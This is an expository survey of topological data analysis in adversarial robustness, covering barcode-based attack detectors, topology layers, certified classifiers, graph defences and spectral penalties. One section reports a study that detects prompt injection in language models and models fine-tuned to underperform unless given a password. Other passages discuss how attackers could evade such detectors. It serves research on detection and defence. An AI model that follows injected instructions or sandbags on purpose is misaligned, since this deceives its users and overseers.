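Points on a line form no loops, but the corners of a square do. If the sides have length 1, they all appear at $r=1$ and enclose an empty middle. The diagonals appear at $r=\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, and the triangles then fill the hole, so the loop's bar runs from 1 to 1.41. A persistence diagram contains the same information as a barcode, but plots each bar as a point whose coordinates are its start and end.

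Researchers usually reduce a barcode to a few numbers, such as the count of loops or the average length of the bars, before giving it to a classifier. *HOLE* (2025) notes that these summaries discard information about which labelled points make up each cluster or loop.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

The bottleneck distance compares two barcodes by pairing up their bars. A bar without a partner can pair with a bar of zero length. The distance is the largest difference between the starts or ends of paired bars, under the pairing that makes this difference smallest.

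Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the barcode. They worked with a function $f$ on a space, and tracked the topology of the region where $f$ is below some level as that level rises. For two functions $f$ and $g$ with persistence diagrams $D(f)$ and $D(g)$,

$$d_B\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\le \max_x|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

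The conditions are mild. The functions must be continuous, for example, and the topology may change at only finitely many levels.

*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) gives the version for points joined according to their distance. The bottleneck distance is at most the largest change in the distance between any two points. If each point moves by at most $\delta$, the distance between any two changes by at most $2\delta$, so no bar end moves by more than $2\delta$. In the four-point example, moving 1 to 1.2 and 5 to 4.8 (so $\delta = 0.2$) gives bars that end at 1.2, 1.2 and 3.6. The last end has moved by 0.4, or $2\delta$. A bar of length at most $4\delta$ can also vanish, because its start and end can each move by up to $2\delta$ and meet.

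*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) restates this bound alongside one for a construction that grows balls around the points. The second bound is $\delta$ instead of $2\delta$ because that construction measures scale by the radius of the balls rather than the distance between their centres.

None of this makes a network robust, because the theorem applies once the features have moved by $\delta$, while an attacker changes the input. If the feature map has Lipschitz constant $K$, an input change of size $\varepsilon$ can move the features by up to $K\varepsilon$ and the bar ends by up to $2K\varepsilon$, and the theorem does not limit $K$.

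It doesn't protect against label changes either, because a barcode depends only on distances. Suppose the four points are features and the decision boundary is at 3, so that 0 and 1 belong to class A and 5 and 6 to class B. An attack that moves the point at 1 to 4 changes its label, but the bars still end at 1, 1, 4 and infinity. Adding 4 to every original feature also preserves the barcode, but puts all four points in class B. The barcode can also change when the labels don't. Moving the original point at 0 to −3 changes no labels, but the bars then end at 1, 4, 4 and infinity.

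### Barcodes of a single input

One way to apply persistent homology to a network is to draw a graph of the activity an input causes. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight times the activation of the neuron it leaves. A neuron with activation 2 and outgoing weights 0.5 and −3 has connections of strength 1 and 6. Clusters of neurons appear and merge as the connections are added from strongest to weakest, which gives each input its own barcode.

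Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, found that the most persistent parts of these graphs differed between clean and attacked inputs. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) reports 98% accuracy for their detector on MNIST.

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) later examined how much of the original picture survives in the graph after an attack. They trained four-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They attacked these networks with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label. Then they trained a second classifier on clean pictures only to predict a picture's class from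 the persistent parts of its graph.

| Data and activation function | Network on clean pictures | Graph classifier on clean pictures | Graph classifier on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

The networks misclassified every attacked picture, yet most of the information about the true class was still present somewhere in their activity. This doesn't make the graph classifier a robust replacement for the network, because the attacker tried to fool only the network.

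Attacks increased the number of connections in the persistent parts of the graph for 100%, 89% and 80% of pictures in the three settings that Gebhart and colleagues report. Random noise of the same length changed the graphs differently, so the length of the perturbation alone does not explain the effect. The added connections did not resemble those of the class that the network wrongly chose.

This last finding seems to conflict with the earlier measurement, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, that attacked pictures usually have features close to the target class. Both may be right, because that measurement used only the last convolutional layer, while the graph covers the whole network. An attack could preserve most of the early activity but redirect it near the end.

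Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, offered an explanation for the extra connections. A trained network has far more weights than it needs, and many of them barely grow during training. Goibert and colleagues called these connections under-optimised and suggested that attacks exploit them, while clean inputs mostly use a few well-trained "highway" connections.

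To test this, they kept only the connections whose weights had grown least in absolute value, from 2.5% of connections in a small MNIST network to 30% in selected layers of a CIFAR-10 network. They computed barcodes from these connections and trained a detector on clean inputs alone. The attacks were PGD with 50 steps, Carlini–Wagner and the Boundary Attack.

They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the barcode detector scored 0.873 against PGD at a radius of 0.01, which means it would rank about one pair in eight in the wrong order. Two established detectors that also use a network's internal activity scored 0.776 and 0.712.

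On CIFAR-10, the barcode detector performed about as well as established detectors. On CIFAR-100, it did best against PGD but could barely distinguish clean inputs from those made by the other two attacks. Goibert and colleagues did not have the CIFAR-100 network's initial weights, so they selected connections by their final size instead of by how much they grew during training.

Some of the signal has little to do with topology. On the small networks, a detector using raw connection strengths was competitive with the established methods. In the two simplest settings, counting the points in the persistence diagram worked as well as comparing whole diagrams. However, under-optimised connections gave better detection than well-trained ones on CIFAR-10, as the hypothesis predicts. The barcode detector also worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks, where the other detectors got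 worse.

The stability theorem bounds the change in a persistence diagram by the largest change in the values it is computed from, whether the noise is random or adversarial. Goibert and colleagues, however, describe the diagrams as stable under random noise but not under adversarial noise. If an attack changes a diagram much more than equally large random noise in the input does, this is probably because the network amplifies the attack more.

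### Barcodes of many inputs together

Another approach is to pass many inputs through the network and treat one layer's outputs as a cloud of points. Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues did this in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality* (2024), using 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a network with 104 layers. They examined the cloud at eight stages between the input and the final output.

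They also estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which it extends. This was 32.4 for the images, rose to 93.5 at the end of the network's first large block, and fell to 16.2 shortly before the classification layer. Where the dimension rose, loops became less prominent, as measured by the logarithm of the ratio of each loop's end to its start.

Gafvert and colleagues suggest that the early layers fold the cloud repeatedly, like a crumpled sheet of paper, and that the folds may make the network vulnerable. They did not run any attacks, so this remains a hypothesis. Folding alone does not explain this vulnerability, because it brings together points that were far apart in the previous layer, whereas an adversarial perturbation requires a small input change to have a large effect. The researchers note that the short paths across a fold may correspond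 to large and unrealistic changes in the input. A fold could still matter if it put two classes close together and the map was steep nearby, but measurements on clean images alone cannot establish this.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, the largest study of this kind, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) analysed six language models (networks trained to predict text) with 3.8 to 70 billion weights. In the main experiment, the attacked inputs were documents with an added instruction intended to divert the model from the user's request. Unlike an attack that makes small changes to pixels, this one adds text, and the change is not limited to a maximum distance from the original input.

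For each input, they recorded a layer's output vector at the last token, typically a list of 4,096 numbers. They drew 64 groups of 4,096 clean inputs and 64 groups of attacked ones, computed a barcode for each group and summarised each barcode with 41 statistics. A simple classifier trained on these statistics identified the attacked groups with 100% accuracy in all six models.

The clouds from attacked inputs generally had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. Their cluster bars also ended later, which means the points were more spread out. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", which is slightly confusing because the cloud expands.

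The most consistent change was the increase in the average end of the cluster bars, which occurred in all six models. The number of loops fell in most cases, but it rose at the last layer examined in the smallest model and showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-weight model. In another experiment, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned two models to underperform on certain questions unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again separated the two conditions perfectly, but in one model the difference in cluster bars changed direction from layer to layer. The evidence for a single signature shared by different attacks is therefore weaker than the perfect accuracies suggest.

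Those accuracies are also for groups of inputs, which are much easier to classify than single inputs. Suppose a measurement is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher for attacked inputs. It would classify a single input correctly about 52% of the time, but averaged over a group of 4,096 inputs, it would classify the group correctly 99.9% of the time. Smaller groups can be enough, and in the later layers of one model, 100 inputs per group gave perfect accuracy. But a detector that has to classify a single document can't average over a group.

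The groups were not independent either. The 64 groups in each condition contain 262,144 vectors in total, but the dataset has only about 62,000 examples, so the same inputs must appear in several groups, and probably in both the training and the test data.

A standard linear classifier did nearly as well on a harder task, labelling vectors one at a time. In one model, its accuracy was 99.5% in the first layer and 100% in the four later layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the two kinds of input, and present barcodes mainly as a way to understand the difference. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026) nevertheless describes their work as a framework for detecting attacks.

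They also produced a barcode for each input by pairing every neuron's activation in one layer with its activation in the next. In one model, attacked inputs had simpler barcodes than clean ones in the early layers and more complex ones from about layer 12. A second model showed a similar crossover around layer 15 or later, but a third showed none. Randomly rearranging the neurons in the first model removed the difference between attacked and clean inputs, so that difference depended on which neurons were connected.

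### Why detection does not imply prevention

An attack can change the shape of a network's activity even if its success doesn't depend on that change. Fay and colleagues provide some evidence of this without using barcodes. They measured how evenly the variation among neighbouring vectors spreads over different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than for clean inputs when the model followed the added instruction, and also when it ignored the instruction and the attack failed. The spread was less even only when the model explicitly refused the instruction.

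This topological difference might not be specific to attacks. The attacked documents contained an extra task, so some of the difference may come from the additional content rather than its purpose. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses barcodes of activation graphs to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and most such inputs involve no attacker.

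Training a network to produce the same barcodes on clean and attacked inputs would not necessarily make it more robust. In the earlier example, the attack that moved a point from 1 to 4 changed the label but left the barcode unchanged. A network trained only to match barcodes could place the attacked features in the middle of the wrong class. The attacks would then be just as successful and harder to detect.

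Evidence for prevention has to come from changing the network and attacking it again. Among these studies, only Goibert and colleagues did this. They removed under-optimised connections from a small MNIST network and measured its accuracy under PGD. Some pruning appeared to help, and 67% looked like a good level, but they tested only this network and left a fuller study to future work. They also did not test whether the change in the barcodes caused any improvement.

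Goibert and colleagues' theoretical argument for pruning is incomplete too. In a ReLU network, each entry of the Jacobian from pixels to scores is a sum over the active paths from one pixel to one score. Each path contributes the product of its weights. They reason that fewer paths should mean a smaller sum and a more robust network. But contributions can have opposite signs. If two paths contribute 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and removing the second raises it to 3.

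Even as detectors, these methods have not been seriously tested, because none faced an attacker who knew about the detector. In Goibert and colleagues' experiments, the Boundary Attack targeted only the classifier. They argue that their detector's success against this attack rules out gradient masking, but a gradient-free attack can test for masking in a detector only if it is also designed to evade that detector.

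Fay and colleagues describe one of their tests as adaptive. It used attacks from a public competition, where contestants had designed some of the attacks to evade another detector that reads a model's internal activity. The contestants were not trying to evade barcodes, so the test measures whether those attacks happen to transfer.

Its result is also hard to interpret. The attacked cloud had 4 loops and 50 cluster bars, while the clean cloud had 12 loops and 64 cluster bars. A cloud has one cluster bar per point, so the attacked cloud apparently contained fewer points, and fewer points tend to form fewer loops. The average end of the cluster bars fell from 55.4 to 51.7, the opposite of the usual pattern, although the median rose from 56.1 to 58.9. Fay and colleagues attribute the lower average to a few points that merged very early.

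An informed attacker would look for a perturbation that changes the label but keeps the barcode within its normal range. This seems feasible, since *Topo-ADV* (2026) has already used barcodes as an attack objective against models that classify three-dimensional shapes. In a 2017 paper that Goibert and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner also bypassed ten earlier methods for detecting adversarial examples.

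## Topology layers and topological losses

Training can change the barcode of a network's features only if barcodes have gradients. It is not obvious that they do, because computing a barcode involves sorting distances and merging clusters. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic solution to 2016. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) turned that solution into a general-purpose network layer that computes barcodes and passes gradients back through them, so training can lengthen or shorten chosen bars.

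### From bars to gradients

Each bar starts or ends when a particular point, edge or filled shape joins the complex. With the points 0, 1, 5 and 6, the bar of length 4 ends when the edge between 1 and 5 appears, so its length is the distance between those two points. For positions $x_1, \dots, x_4$, this length is $x_3 - x_2$. Its gradient is −1 for the point at 1, +1 for the point at 5, and 0 for the other two. Gradient descent therefore shortens the bar by moving the point at 1 to the right and the point at 5 to the left.

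The layer records which parts of the complex started and ended each bar, then uses the chain rule to pass the gradient back to the points. If the points are a network's features, ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient to the network's weights.

The layer must break ties between edges. For example, the four sides of a square all appear at the same distance. Three merge clusters and the fourth closes the loop, but any of the four could count as the last. The layer can choose by a fixed rule or at random, and either choice gives a subgradient, which is one of several valid slopes at a kink.

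Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues use a family of losses with three settings:

$$\mathcal{E}(p,q,i_0)=\sum_{i\ge i_0}|d_i-b_i|^p\left(\frac{d_i+b_i}{2}\right)^q.$$

Here $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the start and end of the $i$-th longest bar. A larger $p$ puts more weight on long bars, and a larger $q$ puts more weight on bars at large scales. The sum begins at bar $i_0$, so it leaves out the longest $i_0-1$ bars. Clusters and loops have separate sums.

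In the four-point example, the cluster bars have lengths ∞, 4, 1 and 1. With $p=1$ and $q=0$, the loss adds up bar lengths. Setting $i_0=2$ leaves out only the infinite bar, so the loss is $4+1+1=6$. It reaches zero only when all four points coincide, so it favours one cluster. Setting $i_0=3$ also leaves out the bar of length 4, so the loss is $1+1=2$. This loss is zero whenever the points occupy at most two positions, so it favours two clusters.

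The gradients of different bars can cancel. With $i_0=2$, the short bar on the left pulls the point at 1 towards 0, while the long bar pulls it equally hard towards 5. The point therefore stays still, as does the point at 5 for the same reason, and only the two outer points move. With $p=2$, the long bar pulls four times as hard as the short ones, so the middle points move towards each other.

Such losses can work quickly. Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues applied $\mathcal{E}(1,0,2)$ to the output of a network that generated pictures of digits, many with stray specks. After 50 training steps with this loss, the network produced digits in a single connected piece.

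However, the gradients are often sparse. As Carrière and colleagues explain, each bar depends on at most two of the values at which parts of the complex appear, which makes convergence slow and erratic. For a cloud of points, the end of a cluster bar depends on one edge, which joins two points. A loop bar depends on two edges, which join at most four points, so a loss that acts on a single loop moves at most four points in a cloud of 1,000. A loss that sums all the finite cluster bars has a less sparse gradient, because every point belongs to an edge that ends some bar.

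Carrière and colleagues describe four remedies. One combines the gradients from nearby orderings of the edges, and another moves many parts of the complex in a single step. A third averages gradients over small random samples of the points. The fourth extends the few non-zero gradients to a smooth field that also moves the neighbouring points. These methods were designed to improve training, but an attacker faced with a sparse gradient could use them too.

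### An attack on topological digit features

Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues also put the layer at the front of an MNIST digit classifier and attacked the classifier. Here the complex is the picture itself. Pixels enter it in order of an assigned value, and the layer records when separate pieces and holes appear and disappear. Brightness alone is not enough to tell digits apart, since a 6 and a 9 both have one piece and one hole. They therefore multiplied each picture by simple functions of position, such as the horizontal coordinate, so that pixels enter in a sweep across the picture. They used eight directions and let $p$ and $q$ each run from 0 to 4, which gives 200 features for pieces and 200 for holes.

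A classifier trained on these features was 80–85% accurate. A gradient attack designed to push each of 1,000 pictures into a randomly chosen class succeeded on 25.2% of them against the topological classifier, compared with 100% against two ordinary networks, one convolutional and one fully connected.

The difference is large, but it provides little evidence about feature-space geometry. The layer replaced the input pixels with 400 fixed measurements, and nothing in the experiment shaped a network's hidden features.

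The result also doesn't mean that the topological classifier had a robust accuracy of 74.8%, because some of the attacks that missed their target class may have pushed the picture into a different wrong class. The classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 80–85%, whereas a convolutional network used elsewhere in the paper had an accuracy of 99%. The main text gives no limit on the size of the perturbations, so the result cannot be compared with robust accuracies at the usual MNIST radius of 0.3.

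The attack may also have been too weak. It was adaptive in that it followed gradients through the topology layer, but it was the only attack tested, and the researchers did not report whether it had converged. They did, however, find adversarial images harder to produce for this classifier.

Sparse gradients could explain that difficulty. Each bar gives a gradient for at most two pixels. When $p=q=0$, the loss only counts bars, so 16 of the 400 features have no useful gradient. When $p$ is 2 or more, a bar's gradient shrinks to zero as its length does, so these features give an attacker almost no guidance on how to open a new hole. Yet new holes can fool the classifier; in one published example, two one-pixel holes were enough to change its prediction from 4 to 8.

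This may be a case of gradient masking. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would have been a good check. Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues wrote that topological features might help to train more robust networks, but that their results showed this would take more work. They left the use of the layer on hidden activations to future research.

### A guarantee in barcode distance

A proof avoids the problem of weak attacks. Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, built a classifier that takes a barcode as its input and comes with a certified radius. Its first stage turns the barcode into a list of numbers called a stable rank. Its second stage consists of units that compute

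$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are adjustable. No such unit can change by more than the largest change in its inputs. The whole classifier therefore has a known Lipschitz constant $K$, which comes from the first stage.

If the correct class leads by a margin $M$, the certified radius is $M/(2K)$. For example, suppose $M=3$ and $K=1$. A change of size 1.5 can lower the correct score by at most 1.5 and raise a rival's by at most 1.5, which is just enough to close the gap. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the method is sound.)

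Agerberg and colleagues tested the classifier on ORBIT5K, a benchmark of point clouds, using only the loop bars. They compared it with Perslay, a standard neural network layer for barcodes, which they attacked with a method derived from Carlini and Wagner's. The table gives accuracies in per cent for changes of different sizes.

| Classifier | Kind of figure | No change | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
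|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perslay | Upper bound, from an attack | 84.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Stable rank network | Lower bound, from a proof | 79.6 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 74.6 | 51.3 |

The certified classifier has 4.8 percentage points lower clean accuracy but is far more robust. The comparison even favours Perslay, because a better attack could only lower Perslay's figures.

All these sizes are bottleneck distances between barcodes, which helps to explain why Perslay does so badly. The bottleneck distance depends only on the worst-matched bar, so adding a thousand tiny bars counts as no larger a change than adding one of the same length. But the thousand bars may greatly change the output of a network that adds up contributions from all the bars. The attack also changes barcodes directly, and some of the barcodes it produces may not belong to any point cloud close to the original.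 Perslay might therefore be less fragile against an attacker who has to move the points themselves.

For point clouds, the stability theorem extends the guarantee to the input. If the barcodes measure scale by the radius of growing balls, a certified radius of 0.1 in barcode distance also covers any perturbation that moves each point by at most 0.1.

This works because the input is itself the point cloud. For the hidden features of an image classifier, a guarantee against pixel perturbations would again require a Lipschitz constant for the feature map.

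### Attacking point clouds through their topology

Attackers can also use gradients of barcodes. *Topo-ADV* moves the points of three-dimensional shapes to fool two ordinary classifiers, PointNet and DGCNN. Its loss has one term for misclassification, one for topology and one for keeping the surface plausible. On ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, the attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of shapes and DGCNN on 100%.

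The paper's ablation does not support its reading of these results as evidence that topology is a weak point of such classifiers. The attack succeeded on 99.19% of shapes with only the misclassification term and on 99.09% with the topological term added. This small effect is not surprising, because the topological term has a weight of 0.001, compared with 10 for misclassification. Ten earlier attacks that ignored topology also succeeded on at least 96% of shapes in the same comparison.

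The barcodes changed during the attack, mainly those of enclosed voids. But the paper does not measure how much the other attacks change them, so the change may be a side effect of moving the points.

One of the formulas also contradicts the attack's aim. The attack is supposed to push the barcode away from that of the clean shape, and part of its topological term is the squared distance between numerical summaries of the two barcodes. But the attack minimises its total loss, and this distance has a positive sign in that loss, so the term as printed pulls the barcodes together. An attacker who wanted to evade a barcode-based detector would need such a term, probably with a much larger weight.

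### Simplifying the decision boundary

Topological losses can also act on the decision boundary. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, penalise boundaries made of many separate pieces. Such pieces often arise when a classifier fits a few mislabelled examples and creates small regions assigned to the wrong class.

Suppose a classifier predicts one class where a function $f$ is positive and the other where it is negative. Each piece of the boundary has a score $\rho$, the smallest change to $f$ that would remove the piece. In one of the paper's examples, $f$ falls to −0.55 on an island of negative values, and a ridge whose lowest point is 0.21 separates the island from the main negative region. Raising the island above zero takes a change of 0.55, but cutting a channel through the ridge takes only 0.21, so $\rho=0.21$. A second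 island has $\rho=0.83$. The penalty is the sum of $\rho^2$ over all pieces except the one with the highest score, here $0.21^2+0.83^2\approx 0.73$.

Chen and colleagues call $\rho$ "robustness", but it measures changes to the classifier, not to its input. They tested the method on kernel logistic regression, a classifier much simpler than a deep network. They measured its error on clean test data, sometimes after training with wrong labels, but did not test it against adversarial attacks. When 20% of the training labels in a two-dimensional problem were wrong, the method's error was 19.4%, compared with about 30% for two methods that smooth the boundary. Kernel logistic regression with conventional penalties did almost as well, at 19.5%.

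The penalty could help in some cases, because removing an island close to a correctly classified picture would increase that picture's adversarial distance. But a boundary in one piece can still be too close to the data. The zigzag map from the earlier one-dimensional example crosses the decision threshold at about 0.042, 0.5 and 0.958. Removing either neighboring pair of crossings simplifies the boundary but leaves one of the two inputs as fragile as before. Lowering the first peak below the threshold removes the first two crossings but leaves the third, which is 0.042 away from input 1. Raising the dip above the threshold removes the last two but leaves the first, which is just as close to input 0.

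High-dimensional data pose another difficulty. Chen and colleagues could cover a two-dimensional problem with a grid of 300 by 300 points, but in higher dimensions they evaluated $f$ only at the training examples and connected each to its three nearest neighbours. An island that contains no training example would not appear in this graph, and adversarial perturbations usually lead to places without training examples.

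### A topological defence for graphs

The most direct use of a topological loss as a defence comes from work on graph data. *When Witnesses Defend* (Arafat, Basu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, for example by assigning a subject to each paper in a citation network. The attacker adds or removes edges, either before training (a poisoning attack) or afterwards (an evasion attack).

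Computing barcodes for a large graph is slow, so Arafat and colleagues' layer builds a much smaller complex from selected "landmark" nodes, such as the 5% with the most connections. The other nodes act as "witnesses" that determine which landmarks to join. The layer computes barcodes for the whole graph and for the neighbourhood of each landmark, and combines them with the features of an ordinary graph network. During training, a loss of the form $\mathcal{E}(p,q,1)$ acts on a second graph, built from the hidden encodings of the local barcodes. The loss is meant to remove short bars, which the researchers expect to contain most of the effects of an attack.

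In the main experiments the layer improved accuracy under attack for every network tested, but the barcodes were computed from the clean graph, before the attacker had changed it. A more realistic version of the experiments used barcodes from the attacked graph. The table gives accuracies in per cent on Cora-ML, a citation network, when a poisoning attack called mettack could change 10% of the edges. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are standard graph networks, and GNNGuard is an existing defence.

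| Network | Without the layer | Barcodes from the clean graph | Barcodes from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4 | 73.4 | 71.3 |
| GAT | 72.6 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| GCN with GNNGuard | 69.1 | 80.0 | 70.2 |

Most of the improvement disappears when the attacker can also affect the barcodes. With GNNGuard, for example, it falls from almost 11 percentage points to 1. The remaining gains are about as large as the layer's gains on unattacked graphs, where it raised GCN's accuracy from 82.9% to 83.8%.

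It is also unclear how much the topological loss contributes, because the ablation tests the local barcodes alone, the global barcodes alone, and both with the loss, but not both without it.

The attacks in these experiments targeted a fixed ordinary network rather than the defended one. Arafat and colleagues also ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker knew the defended network and could change 20% of the edges. In the evasion version on Cora-ML, GCN scored 60.06% without the layer and 60.31% with it. This gain comes from a single run and is smaller than the variation between runs in the main experiments, which was about one percentage point. Other combinations gained more. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, the layer raised the accuracy of a defence called GADC from 52.0% to 87.9% under evasion, but only to 54.8% under poisoning.

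Even this attacker was weaker than a fully adaptive one, because it could not follow gradients through the barcodes, whose computation Arafat and colleagues considered non-differentiable. Shortest-path lengths in an unweighted graph change in jumps, but attacks of this kind already treat edges as continuous while searching for the best ones to change. An attacker could do the same here and use the gradients of a topology layer, or replace the barcodes with a smooth approximation. Until someone tries such an attack, the large gain on Polblogs could be due to gradient masking.

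The paper also gives stability guarantees, but two steps in the proofs do not hold. The first is the inference that limiting the number of changed edges also limits the change in path lengths. Removing one edge from a ring of 100 nodes increases the distance between that edge's endpoints from 1 to 99. The second, in the proof for the topological loss, is the claim that every bounded function is Lipschitz, with the bound as its constant. But $\sin(1000x)$ is bounded by 1 and has a slope of 1,000 at zero. The guarantees therefore do not show that small attacks have small effects.

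### Topological losses on hidden features

A brief search found no topological loss on an image classifier's hidden features that had been tested with AutoAttack or a fully adaptive attack. The closest methods use geometry instead of barcodes. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), for instance, trains networks so that the similarities among the features of attacked images match those among the features of clean images. Despite its name, "topology-preserving" adversarial training also uses relations between neighbouring images.

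A barcode loss on clean features may not be enough by itself to make a network robust, partly because the loss depends on the features' scale. Dividing all the features in the four-point example by ten reduces the loss with $i_0=2$ from 6 to 0.6, but the last layer can undo the rescaling, so the network need not become any more robust.

The loss also does not use labels, so the two clusters it favours with $i_0=3$ could each contain pictures from both classes. Applying the loss with $i_0=2$ to each class separately would avoid this, but would mainly reinforce the neural collapse that long ordinary training already tends to produce.

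A loss on clean features also does not control how the feature map behaves between the clean examples. For instance, every barcode loss has the same value for the straight and zigzag maps. Including attacked images in the loss would address this, but any improvement might then come from those images rather than from the topology. Separating the two effects would require comparing adversarial training with and without the topological term.

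That comparison would be fairly easy to run. A topological loss is needed only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary one, and AutoAttack can be run on it without modification. By contrast, a topology layer at the front of a classifier stays there after training, so an attacker has to deal with its sparse gradients.

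## Penalising singular values up to the feature space

Topological losses on clean features do not limit how much the feature map stretches small changes to the input. Penalties on singular values target this stretching more directly. Researchers call these penalties spectral, but also use the word for two other kinds of method that work quite differently.

### Three meanings of "spectral"

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its eigenvalues or singular values, so the meaning of a spectral method depends on the matrix:

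- The singular values of a weight matrix or a Jacobian describe how far the features move when a single picture changes slightly.
- The eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix describe how much the features vary from picture to picture in each direction.
- The eigenvectors of a graph that joins similar pictures assign a number to each picture, with similar numbers for neighbours.

A network's feature covariance can look harmless even when its Jacobian is dangerously large. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the straight and zigzag maps have the same covariance on the clean inputs, although the zigzag is up to 12 times as steep.

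Interest in the covariance came from neuroscience. Researchers who recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice found that the $n$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of their responses was roughly proportional to $1/n$, and conjectured that this balances expressive power and robustness. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) penalised departures from this pattern in networks trained on MNIST. With the penalty, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons was significantly more accurate than an ordinary one under FGSM and under 40 steps of PGD, although it had not trained on any attacked pictures. Nassar and colleagues showed only the best of the three penalty strengths they tried, and acknowledged that the results were far below the state of the art.

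Their next experiment suggests that controlling the covariance of the last hidden layer is not enough to make a network robust. In networks with three hidden layers, they rescaled the activity of the second so that it varied equally in every direction. This made a fully connected network more fragile, and imposing a $1/n$ spectrum on its last hidden layer did not restore its robustness, although it did help a convolutional network. The rescaling probably does harm by enlarging the Jacobian. If the activity in some direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, rescaling it to 1 also multiplies any change that an attacker makes in that direction by 100.

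*Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) uses a related penalty on the singular values of the matrix of learned features. The penalty is meant to stop networks from relying on easy but misleading features, not to help them resist attacks.

The graph method starts from distances between pictures. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, join any two pictures at most $T$ apart and use the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix as a feature. This eigenvector gives each picture a value, such that the values average zero, their squares add up to 1, and the squared differences between neighbours are as small as possible in total. Suppose the data form two clusters, with distances of at most $4\varepsilon$ within each cluster and at least $10\varepsilon$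 between them. With $T=6\varepsilon$, the feature has one value on the first cluster and the opposite value on the second. Moving every picture by $\varepsilon$ changes distances by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the clusters stay connected and separate and the feature does not change. For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues prove that the feature changes by at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}},$$

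apart from a possible change of sign. Here $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue, and the plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds of $T+2\varepsilon$ and $T-2\varepsilon$. They also prove a partial converse: in some settings, if this feature is not robust, then no feature that varies as much across the data is robust. The method needs the distances between all pairs of pictures, which makes it expensive. Garg and colleagues tested classifiers built on these features only with transferred attacks, and warned that stronger attacks might do more damage.

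### From Parseval networks to Jacobian penalties

Work on singular values began with individual layers. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, keep each weight matrix close to orthogonal during training. Luo and colleagues explain that this helps because a matrix with $W^\top W = I$ preserves all distances, so a stack of such layers cannot amplify a perturbation. Some later networks enforce such a limit exactly, which makes guarantees possible, whereas a penalty only discourages large singular values.

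Yoshida and Miyato proposed such a penalty in the same year, mainly to improve accuracy on new data. For a network with weight matrices $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(L)}$, they added

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sigma_{\max}\big(W^{(l)}\big)^2$$

to the training loss, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the spectral norm and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This differs from weight decay, the common penalty on the sum of all squared weights, which equals the sum of all squared singular values. A matrix with singular values 5 and 5 has the same sum of squares, 50, as one with 7 and 1, but the second can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 7 instead of 5. For a fixed sum of squares, a matrix therefore has a larger spectral norm if it acts mainly in a few directions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) analyses networks of this kind, which are easy to compress,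 and relates their Lipschitz constants to the leading singular values of their layers.

Penalties on weight matrices also ignore the activation functions between them. A sigmoid neuron with a very large input has a slope near zero, so it passes on almost none of a small perturbation, even if its weights are large. *DREG* (2026) argues that a uniform limit on spectral norms therefore constrains all layers equally, whether or not they amplify perturbations. *DREG* instead penalises each layer according to its actual derivatives on the training data.

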